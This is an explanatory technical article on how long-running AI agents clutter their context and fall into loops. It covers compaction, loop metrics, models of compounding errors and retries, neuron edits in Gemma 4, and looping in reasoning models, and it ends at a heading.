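# How Long-Running AI Agents Clutter Their Own Context and Get Stuck in Loops

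## How an agent's context fills up, and what counts as a loop

An AI agent is a language model that runs repeatedly on one task. On each run it chooses an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search, and on the next run it reads the result. The model retains nothing about the task between runs, so it relies entirely on its context, the text it reads before choosing each action. As the task continues, more and more of that text comes from the agent's own earlier work.

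On a short task this does little harm. Over hundreds of actions, the record can fill with repeated file listings, failed attempts and conclusions that later work has made false. The agent may then make more mistakes, lose track of what the user asked for, or keep repeating a command that returns the same result. Context pollution is material from the agent's own activity that makes its later output worse. A loop is repetition that adds no new information. Both occur in coding assistants, web-research agents and models that play video games, though small open models generally loop far more often than the largest commercial ones.

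### The agent cycle

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. The harness, which is the software around the model, does most of the work:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from system instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on file permissions and the current directory, and the user's request.
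2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured piece of text with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. If the model has produced a call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output to the prompt, and sends the whole of it back to the model.

The cycle ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file. The model first issues a command that prints the file, which adds the file's text to the context. The second prompt contains the first one word for word, with three new items at the end. An agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times before it returns control to the user.

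None of these four steps removes text. A failed command stays in the record next to the one that worked, along with its error message and the reasoning that led to it. If the agent reads a file and then edits it, the old version stays in the record too. Even corrections add text. When the working directory changes mid-session, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place. The full ordered record of actions and results, called the trajectory, is useful to a person who wants to know what happened. The model also bases its next decision on this record, so it has to work out on its own which parts are still true.

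### The arithmetic of re-reading

Models count text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For example, an agent that starts with a 3,000-token prompt and adds 1,700 tokens at every step has 3,000 + 1,700*n* tokens in its context after *n* steps. The total number of tokens processed grows faster than the context, because each call processes everything that earlier steps added. Over *n* calls, that total is 3,000*n* + 1,700 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

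| Steps | Tokens in the context | Tokens processed in all calls so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,700 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 106,500 |
| 50 | 88,000 | about 2.2 million |
| 100 | 173,000 | about 8.7 million |
| 200 | 343,000 | about 34.4 million |

Going from 100 steps to 200 roughly doubles the context and quadruples the processing. If 30 of the first 100 steps were repeats, duplicates take up 51,000 tokens, or 29% of the context. The model also rereads each duplicate at every later step. By step 100, it has processed a duplicate from step 20 another 80 times, which adds 136,000 tokens of reading for a result the agent already had.

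These totals don't account for prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation while the beginning of the prompt stays identical. Bolin explains that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. Caching reduces the computation that duplicates require, but they remain in the text the model works from.

Real runs reach this size. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on the software-repair tasks of SWE-rebench. The total presumably counts tokens again each time the model re-reads them, in which case the model read about 52,000 tokens per call on average.

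### Compaction

Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can handle in one call. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the practical limit is often lower, because a model's reasoning can become unacceptably poor well before the window is full. A long-running agent therefore needs a way to shrink the record of its run.

The most common method is compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with a shorter summary and the run continues from there. Codex users at first had to type a command to do this, but Codex now does it automatically once the token count passes a threshold. With a threshold of 100,000 tokens, the agent in the example above would compact for the first time after step 58. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes its message history to the model to summarise. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary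 keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool output, and the agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of loops, uses a simpler version. When the history passes 4,096 tokens, its harness keeps the system prompt, the task and the six latest messages, and replaces the rest with a summary written by the same model. At the next compaction, the text to be replaced includes the old summary, so the model summarises a summary. After several rounds, an early finding may be reduced to a phrase or lost entirely.

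Writers define "compaction" differently. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) uses the word only for rewriting the history. It treats deleting old tool results as trimming, and using files or helper agents to hold material outside the main context as isolation. Anthropic counts deleting old tool results as a light form of compaction. The distinction matters for evidence about loops because deleting a result and summarising it leave the agent with different records of what it has done.

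Compaction is also hard to time. If a harness compacts only when the window is nearly full, the agent works for many steps with stale and mistaken text in its context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* notes that compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask and erase details the agent still needs.

### Rot, poisoning and pollution

The terms for what goes wrong in long contexts are recent and unsettled. "Context rot" dates from June 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, credits it to Workaccount2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. The commenter wrote of models that "They poison their own context" and blamed the worst decline on distractions and dead ends. With Gemini 2.5, the commenter noticed some rot at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. The commenter's remedy was to ask for a summary and paste it into a new session,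 which amounts to compaction by hand.

Within a month the term had acquired a narrower sense. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models on simple tasks, varying the length of the input while holding the difficulty fixed. Performance fell as the input grew. In this sense a context can rot without containing any errors, although the report also found that sentences similar to the right answer but wrong made performance worse. A first-person account of the study's origin, also titled *Context Rot*, describes traces from the software benchmark SWE-bench in which an agent made the same mistake several times and forgot critical information as its run went on. The published experiments use planted facts, chat histories and strings of repeated words, so they bear more directly on the length of an agent's context than on the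 effect of its failed attempts.

Breunig (2025), in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, uses the narrower term "context poisoning" for an error that enters the context and that the model then keeps consulting. Google DeepMind had already used the term in its technical report on Gemini 2.5, for an agent playing Pokémon whose written goals and summary contained false statements about the game. The agent could fixate on a goal it could not reach, and the misinformation could take a very long time to undo. Breunig names three other faults: distraction, where the model relies too heavily on a long history; confusion, where superfluous material makes a response worse; and clash, where parts of the context contradict each other. Willison, in *How to Fix Your Context*, presents all four as patterns of context rot, a far broader use of the phrase than Chroma's.

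The term "context pollution" has a similar history. Anthropic uses it, without defining it, for a problem it says will affect context windows of every size. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) cite that article in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* and define the term as a model's over-reliance on its own earlier replies, which carries errors, invented facts and habits of style into later ones. They distinguish this from a general decline in performance as the context gets longer, because the carry-over they had flagged disappeared when they replaced the old replies with filler of the same length.

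Some security writers count hostile text as context pollution. *Context Window Pollution*, a glossary entry in the Non-Human & AI Identity Journal, covers adversarial instructions along with stale output and irrelevant prompts. Text that an attacker plants in a web page or document is a separate problem, called prompt injection, and the defence is to control whose instructions the model follows. An agent can pollute its context without any attacker, through ordinary tool results and its own mistakes.

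### Two definitions of a loop

Chen and colleagues define a loop by comparing each step with all the steps before it. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation, meaning the text that the tool returns. A function $\kappa$ puts the call into a standard form, and the pair

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

serves as the step's signature. Step $t$ is a repeat if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. On this measure the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs on CodeGym, a set of coding problems recast as tool-use tasks, even with its full history in view.

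Another CodeGym run by the same model, in which the harness had already compacted 13 earlier turns, shows the pattern. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It called a search tool that returned the position of an unvisited server, row 3, column 0. After some other useful work, it ran the same search twice more and got the same position both times, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are repeats. The agent marked the server later in the run.

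The observation belongs in the signature because the same call can be worth making twice. An agent that checks a growing build log every minute issues the same command but reads new lines each time, so none of its checks counts as a repeat. If the log doesn't change between two checks, the second does count, although waiting may have been right. Comparing signatures can also flag a useful action. If an agent runs a test suite, edits the code, runs the suite again and gets exactly the same failure, the signatures match, even though the agent has learned that its edit did not help.

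The test probably errs more often by missing repetition. The function $\kappa$ removes only differences in whitespace and argument order, and the two observations must match byte for byte. Web searches for "1992 climate treaty signatories" and "countries that signed the climate treaty in 1992" count as different calls, even though they may return the same pages. So do two shell commands that print the same file in different ways. A time stamp in the output is enough to hide an otherwise exact repeat. A low loop rate therefore means that verbatim repetition was rare, but it doesn't show how often the agent tried the same failed idea in new words.

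*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve or stall during a run, works from the state of the environment instead. A cycle is a stretch of the run that leaves a state $s_i$ and comes back to the same state $s_j$, with no smaller cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. One cycle by itself may be ordinary exploration. It becomes a loop when the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that such repetitions take up:

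$$\text{LR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{loops}} (j - i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

Suppose an agent on a grid takes ten actions, and four of them are attempts to move up past the edge of the map. The first attempt is a cycle and the other three are loops of one action each, so the loop ratio is 30%.

The two definitions agree for this agent, since the signature test also finds three repeats. They differ on the server search. If searching changes nothing in the environment, *TIDE*'s rule counts only the third search, because other work came between the first and the second. The rule also doesn't count the rerun of the test suite, because the edit put the code into a new state. Applying *TIDE*'s rule requires observing the state, which is easy in a puzzle and hard on the open web, whereas the signature test needs only the log of calls and results. Both miss paraphrased repeats, because *TIDE* also matches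 text exactly in its text-based environments. For agents that operate a graphical interface, it compares screenshots using a similarity score with a very strict threshold.

The loop rate and the loop ratio are easy to confuse. If every run has fifty steps, and exactly one step in each repeats the previous action to no effect, the loop rate is 100% and the loop ratio is 2%.

### Repeated text, repeated actions and unbounded code

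People also say a model is "looping" when it writes the same sentence over and over within a single response. This is a fault in text generation, and neither definition above covers it, because the model has not finished its output and the harness has no new call to run. In an action loop, by contrast, every response may be fluent and contain fresh reasoning but end with the same call.

A third kind of repetition lies in the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for code in which model calls, tool calls or retries can trigger one another with no effective limit. Its main example is a function in the open-source project bisheng. The function calls a model, and if the reply ends in a web-search call, it adds the model's message and a tool message to the history and sends the longer history back. The function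 has no counter or timeout, so it stops only when the model stops calling tools.

Such code may run for years without trouble, because most models do stop making requests. The fault is in the software before anyone starts the agent. An attacker could trigger it with a crafted input, but so could a model that simply keeps going after it has its answer. An action loop can arise even in a harness with every sensible limit in place. A cap on the number of steps bounds the waste, but the agent can still use every permitted step on the same search. Hou and colleagues exclude such loops from their analysis when the source code gives no sign of them.

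## Mathematical models of compounding errors and failed retries

The simplest mathematical model of a long agent run leaves out the effects of a cluttered context, so it provides a baseline for measuring any extra harm the clutter causes.

### The constant-error baseline

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *H* steps is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives

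$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to relate a model's accuracy on one step to the length of task it can finish. For even odds of success (*s* = 0.5), an agent that is right 99% of the time on each step can go 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can go 693. At 99% accuracy, 13% of runs would get through 200 steps.

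The formula assumes that steps are independent, that *p* stays the same throughout, and that the agent never corrects itself. In practice, coding agents often repair their own mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as runs went on.

Pollution would make *p* depend on what is in the context. If clutter raised the error rate by 0.01 percentage points at every step, starting from 1%, the agent's chance of having made no errors would fall to 50% after about 54 steps instead of 69. If the first error ends the run, self-conditioning (a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own) has no effect on *H*, because later errors can't make the outcome worse. It matters only when the agent has some chance of recovering.

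In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 software requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. The agents failed 3–6% of requests, depending on the model, and the rate did not fall along the chain. Compounded over 20 requests, a 3% failure rate predicts that 54% of chains will have no failures, and a 6% rate predicts 29%. The measured range was 56% to 28%.

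The share of chains that ended with working code ranged from 39% to 67%. The same calculation does not predict this share, because it also depends on what happens after a failure. The agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the tests that failed, and they failed about twice as often when a request built on code that was already broken.

### What success curves can hide

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error idea to data from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a person. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice that long. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. METR estimated these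 lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Later fits suggested that success drops more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. That would be evidence against context pollution, which should make late steps riskier. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve of this shape can't show that the risk declines within a task. This is because some tasks are harder than others and agents tend to fail the hard ones early, leaving the easier ones, as Ord had noted in a footnote.

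For example, suppose an agent's error rate per step is 0.1% on half of its tasks and 5% on the other half. Its average error rate on the first step is 2.6%. After 50 steps, more than nine in ten of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average error rate among surviving runs has fallen to 0.5%, even though the rate on each task has not changed. The average could also fall if the error rate rose within every task.

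### Yang's model of retries

When an agent fails at a task and tries again, the failed attempt often stays in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the effect with two probabilities. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$. After a failure, every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$, however many failures have built up. All *K* attempts fail only if the first one fails and so do the other *K* − 1, so the chance of success within *K* attempts is

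$$P_K = 1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - p_1)^{K-1}$$

If $p_1$ equals $p_0$, this becomes the usual formula for independent attempts, $1 - (1 - p_0)^K$.

Yang's main example uses figures from the *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* by Verdent, which makes a coding agent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues checked by human developers. Verdent's agent resolved 76.1% of them on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang sets $p_0$ to 0.761 and solves for the $p_1$ that gives 0.812 at *K* = 3, which is 0.113. Three independent attempts with the same $p_0$ would have reached 0.986.

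| Attempts allowed | Yang's fit | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 99.9% |

On these figures, an agent that keeps its failures in view needs 15 attempts to reach 95%, while independent attempts need three. Yang also converts the result into error rates per step, which rise about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%, assuming eight steps per attempt. The increase would be 3.7-fold for a one-step task and 7.9-fold for a hundred-step one.

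### The same numbers without pollution

Yang reports that the model fits Verdent's results with an error below 0.001, but Yang fitted its two free parameters to only two numbers. Any three-attempt result between 76.1% and 98.6% would have given an equally close fit, so the fit is not evidence that pollution occurred. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and doesn't specify whether the agent could still read its earlier attempts.

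Differences in task difficulty explain the figures just as well. Suppose the agent always solves 73.05% of the tasks and has an independent 11.3% chance of solving each of the other 26.95% on every attempt. It then solves 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 1 − 0.2695 × 0.887³, or 81.2%, within three. Adding a fourth or fifth attempt would not help to choose between the two explanations, because 0.2695 × 0.887 equals Yang's 1 − $p_0$ and they therefore give the same success rate for any number of attempts.

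The retries do badly here because a failure is a sign that the task is hard. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula for a single reasoning step. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the share of cases still unsolved after *R* independent attempts is the average of $(1 - p)^R$ over all cases. This share never drops below the share of cases for which *p* is zero. When difficulty varies, it is higher than the result of putting the average *p* into $(1 - p)^R$.

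Yang's own data show the same pattern. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made fresh, independent retries, but their results also fell far short of what the simple formula predicts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) found similar shortfalls when they ran agents ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | One attempt | Five fresh attempts | Five attempts if all tasks were equally hard | Source |
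|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% | Yang |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% | Yang |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | Bjarnason and colleagues |

Yang attributes the first two gaps to task difficulty and treats them as outside the model. Yet the retry formula would fit both agents, with $p_1$ close to 0.07, even though neither had a failed attempt in context. One should therefore expect a low fitted $p_1$ with or without pollution.

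Successes also cluster. DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with about 0.5% expected if every task were equally difficult. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 runs by open coding models and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between the outcomes of attempts at the same task. A correlation of 1 would mean that every attempt at a task ended the same way. The pollution-free population above implies a correlation of 0.85, slightly above the measured range.

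Pollution may still have affected Verdent's runs, but Yang assumes it by setting $p_1$ below $p_0$. The advice to clear the context before every retry follows from that assumption alone. If a failed attempt leaves a useful error message, a retry that can read it may do better than a fresh one.

### A loop that may never end

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that repeats a single action. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Let $e_k$ be the chance that the agent breaks out after the *k*th repeat. The chance that it is still looping after *n* repeats is

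$$(1 - e_1)(1 - e_2)\cdots(1 - e_n)$$

The chance that a loop is still running is the product of the chances of not escaping at each repeat. If the chance of escape is constant and above zero, this product shrinks towards zero and the loop always ends. At 1% per repeat, a loop lasts 100 repeats on average. But each repeat also puts another copy of the action into the context, which might make another repeat more likely. Suppose the chance of escape starts at one half and halves every time. The product is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, which settles at about 0.289, so about 29% of loops never end. Nearly all the others end within the first few repeats.

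How quickly the chance of escaping the loop declines makes a large difference. If it is 1/2 on the first repeat, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the share still looping after *n* repeats is 1/(*n* + 1). Every loop eventually ends, but 1% are still going after 99 repeats.

A log of loop lengths is not enough to establish that repetition makes escape harder, because a mixture of loops whose escape chances never change can produce exactly the same distribution of lengths as the halving model. In that mixture, 29% of loops never end, another 29% have a one-half chance of ending at each repeat, 19% have a three-quarters chance, and the rest have higher chances.

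Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, prove a related result about when to restart an agent. They compare a run that is one call from success with a run on a task that agents solve either immediately or never. If the only evidence is that neither run has succeeded yet, the two look identical, but the right choice is to continue the first and restart the second.

### Data that could separate pollution from difficulty

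Models like these can show how much a given amount of pollution would matter and which experiment would detect it. One such experiment would give Verdent's agent another attempt, with an empty context, at each task it failed once. Under Yang's model, it should solve 76.1% of them. If difficulty explains the shortfall, it should solve 11.3%, the same as when the failed attempt is still in its context.

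A fair comparison would run both kinds of retry on the same failed tasks, with the same budget and starting files. It would also need a third group of retries given neutral text as long as the failed attempt, because a long context can hurt performance whatever it contains. *PAUSE* (2026), a system that steers coding agents before their first edit, shows why the budgets should be equal. Of 223 failed tasks, agents with a new plan solved 79 when they kept their history from before the first edit and 81 when they started afresh. But the fresh runs had a full budget, while the others had only what was left of theirs, so keeping the history could have an advantage that these results don't show.

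Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, compared ways of retrying the same failures. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to write programs for a simulated robot arm, and reset the scene before each retry. Of 252 initial failures, the model recovered 68.3% within five fresh attempts. With short written guidance chosen by type of failure, it recovered 85.3%. When the prompt also contained the failed program and told the model to edit it, recovery fell to 21.4%. Context pollution could cause a drop like this, but so could the instruction to edit rather than write a new program. Showing the failed program and asking for a new one would help separate these explanations.

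To measure errors within a run, Zhao recommends giving the agent tasks of different lengths that begin with identical steps, then checking whether it is still correct at the same step in each. In one such test, the small open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. Those 24 steps were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. In a further experiment, Zhao traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than to the model's own errors.

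Cuadron and Gupta separated the difficulty of a request from the damage an agent had already done to the files. They measured how often an agent failed the next request after making a mistake that nobody had pointed out, and how often the same model failed that request on the original developers' working code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the time on its own broken code and 5.6% on the developers' code. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 28.5% and 13.5%. Claude Fable 5 had a smaller gap, 21.8% against 13.1%, which could be due to chance.

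They also tried starting a new conversation while leaving the broken code in place. This made little difference to Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6, but Fable 5 failed 4.1 percentage points more often than when it continued the old conversation. Most of the harm in these chains therefore came through the files, which emptying the context does not repair.

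## Inside the model: repeated text and circular reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. When the latest words match an earlier passage in the context, the model tends to favour whatever followed that passage. This helps it copy a file name correctly, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat any sentence already in the context.

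### How repeated text reinforces itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), using a model with 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. After just one earlier copy, more than 90% of the token probabilities went up. They kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. This happened even with strings of random words. The probabilities rose faster for sentences that were likely from the start, as a model's own output usually is.

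*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to 200 copies and to eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probabilities again rose steeply over the first few copies, and in most models they then kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the odds that the typical token would continue the loop were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

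They also calculated how long a loop should last. To find the chance that a loop survives, you multiply the chances of it surviving each repeat, as in the earlier illustration of a loop that may never end, but here those chances come from the model's own probabilities. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a 99% chance of continuing the loop, the chance of another complete copy is 82%, and the model writes 4.5 more copies on average. At 99.9% per token, the average is about 49.

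The sampling rule can remove every exit from a loop. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes for their probabilities to reach a threshold such as 0.9. If one token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one left. A sentence whose tokens each have a 95% chance would then repeat until the model hit its output limit. Sampling from all tokens would usually end the loop before another full copy. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages that Chen and Wang tested had no exit by the last ten copies, depending on the model, while all of them had an exit without a threshold.

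Even when a model can leave a loop, it may not do so before the response reaches its length limit. With no threshold and a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 structured responses (such as JSON, tables and logs), compared with 59 under its default settings. Raising the temperature to 1, which makes the choice of token more random, reduced the number to 24. Under the default settings, 21% of the model's structured responses contained a loop, but none of its prose responses did. Agents often write their tool calls in similar formats.

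Penalising text that the model has already written is a simple remedy for repetition, but it also hinders copying that the model needs to do. DRY, a widely used penalty on repeated sequences, cut success at repeating text on request from above 90% to about 10%. It also lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) suggests a reason for this conflict. It identified internal features that became more active as text repeated. Amplifying them made normal output repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition, but the same features were also active when repetition was normal and wanted.

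Researchers disagree about why models tend to repeat text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits inside the network. The two overlap because repetition in the training text affects whether those circuits form.

### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

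If particular parts of a network sustain a loop, changing those parts should reduce looping. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues tried this in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) on four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. Their eight prompts asked for lists, such as the noble gases, the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, with thinking on and with it off, which gave 128 responses per model. Each response could be up to 1,536 tokens long.

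A response counted as a tight loop if it ended with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. Four consecutive lines with the same content, ignoring list numbers, counted as a soft loop. In one soft loop, the smallest model, E2B, listed constellations mostly correctly up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. With thinking off, it looped on this prompt in seven of eight runs. Compared with human judgments of 81 outputs, the two tests caught 82% of the repetitive outputs, and 12% of the outputs they flagged were not repetitive.

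To find the parts responsible, Lazaridis and colleagues took one looping response from each model. They switched off the attention or feed-forward part of each layer in turn and measured how the probability of the next loop token changed. In three of the models, they then scored each neuron *n* in the promising layers:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position *p*, and *t* is the loop token. The score estimates how much the log-probability of *t* would change without the neuron, so a negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop. The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so for that model the researchers looked for experts that became more active once the loop began. They chose the final edits by regenerating complete responses, because the layer with the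 strongest signal was not always the best one to edit.

In E2B, silencing the three neurons that most supported the loop cut the number of looping runs from 13 to 4. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output eliminated all 13 but lowered the worst-affected benchmark score by 2.6 points. Reversing it slightly less and amplifying a second neuron also eliminated the loops, and the largest drop on any benchmark was 0.7 points.

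The real test used new seeds and six other prompts, of which four were rewordings of the originals and two asked for new lists.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops in 128 original runs | Loops in 96 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons silenced | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons silenced | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

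The single-neuron edit did much worse here than on the original runs. It stopped 5 loops but started 3 new ones, reducing the total only from 6 to 4. The number of responses that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81. All the loops in the table's last column came from the reworded prompts. The two new lists caused none before or after the edits, so the results don't show whether the edits help on other tasks.

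There is also little evidence that the edits acted on a dedicated loop circuit. Random edits of the same size and kind worked about as well in the 26B model, and in E2B with thinking on. When the team repeated the search on six looping responses from each of E4B and 31B, the layer with the strongest signal never matched the one they had edited.

With a budget of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models also often failed by revising the same uncertain fact over and over, in one case using thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode. Some of these responses ended in exact repetition, while others kept changing the wording and so went undetected by the loop tests. The edits mostly turned exact repetition into reworded repetition, because suppressing repetition can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. A similar edit to Qwen3.5-4B removed the repetition from 111 responses, but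 54 of those still ran to the token limit.

### Why thinking models go in circles

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, a US high-school maths contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, and QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones.

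A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, and they describe two ways these errors produce loops.

In the first, the step that makes progress is harder to learn than the step that goes back. Suppose the training examples move forward 70% of the time and start over 30% of the time, but the model can't tell the right way forward from four wrong ones. It splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Starting over is now the most likely choice, so a model that always takes the most likely choice will start over every time. A small model trained on a graph puzzle with these proportions reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts at temperature 0, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

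The second involves small errors that persist. In another version of the puzzle, the model should have had no preference among five routes, but it slightly favoured some of them. On 80% of consecutive visits to the same junction, it favoured the same route as before, so it kept returning to routes that had already failed. Similarly, on a problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly reached a contradiction, restarted the analysis and made the same mistake.

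Raising the temperature largely removed the loops but did not correct what the models had learned. At temperature 1, the model in the first puzzle needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

The evidence on whether larger models loop less is mixed. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, and found no significant correlation between model size and looping. The looping rate of the distilled Qwen models fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but the rates for the three Qwen3 models were all between 27% and 31%. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, since Qwen3-8B looped less than half as often as the distilled 7B model.

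Commercial models looped much less often. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and nearly all of these loops were repeated digits rather than repeated reasoning. Both models are now more than a year old. LoopBench problems also don't allow skipped steps and can require hundreds of decimal places. Neither model looped on AIME 2025.

Duan, Pang and their team also examined the internal states of a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. They grouped its sentences by these states and found that the model's reasoning began to cycle through the same groups before its wording repeated. When exact repetition began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped abruptly to almost nothing. Most of the model's attention went to the start of the context and to the latest text, which by then consisted of copies.

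### Redundant reasoning that still finishes

A model that repeats itself is not always stuck. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) labels a response as persistent looping only if the wording recurs and the model runs to its token limit. A response that states an equation twice and then ends normally doesn't qualify, and one that reconsiders endlessly in different words gets a separate label.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy in responses that ended with a correct answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer immediately. If the first correct answer comes after step *k* of *N*, the redundancy is 1 − *k*/*N*, so a 40-step response that needs only its first 8 steps is 80% redundant. Across four open thinking models and two sets of maths problems, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the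 eight combinations, at least half of the responses needed only the first step to reach a correct answer.

These figures probably overstate the waste. A model that can solve an easy problem without thinking will appear to need almost none of its reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same shortened reasoning instead, redundancy was 31% to 60%. The measure also stops at the first correct answer, which may be a lucky guess that the model would have abandoned a step later.

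No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for agents. It would be harder to do, because cutting an agent's reasoning short could change its next tool call and everything that follows.

### Actions become predictable before a loop

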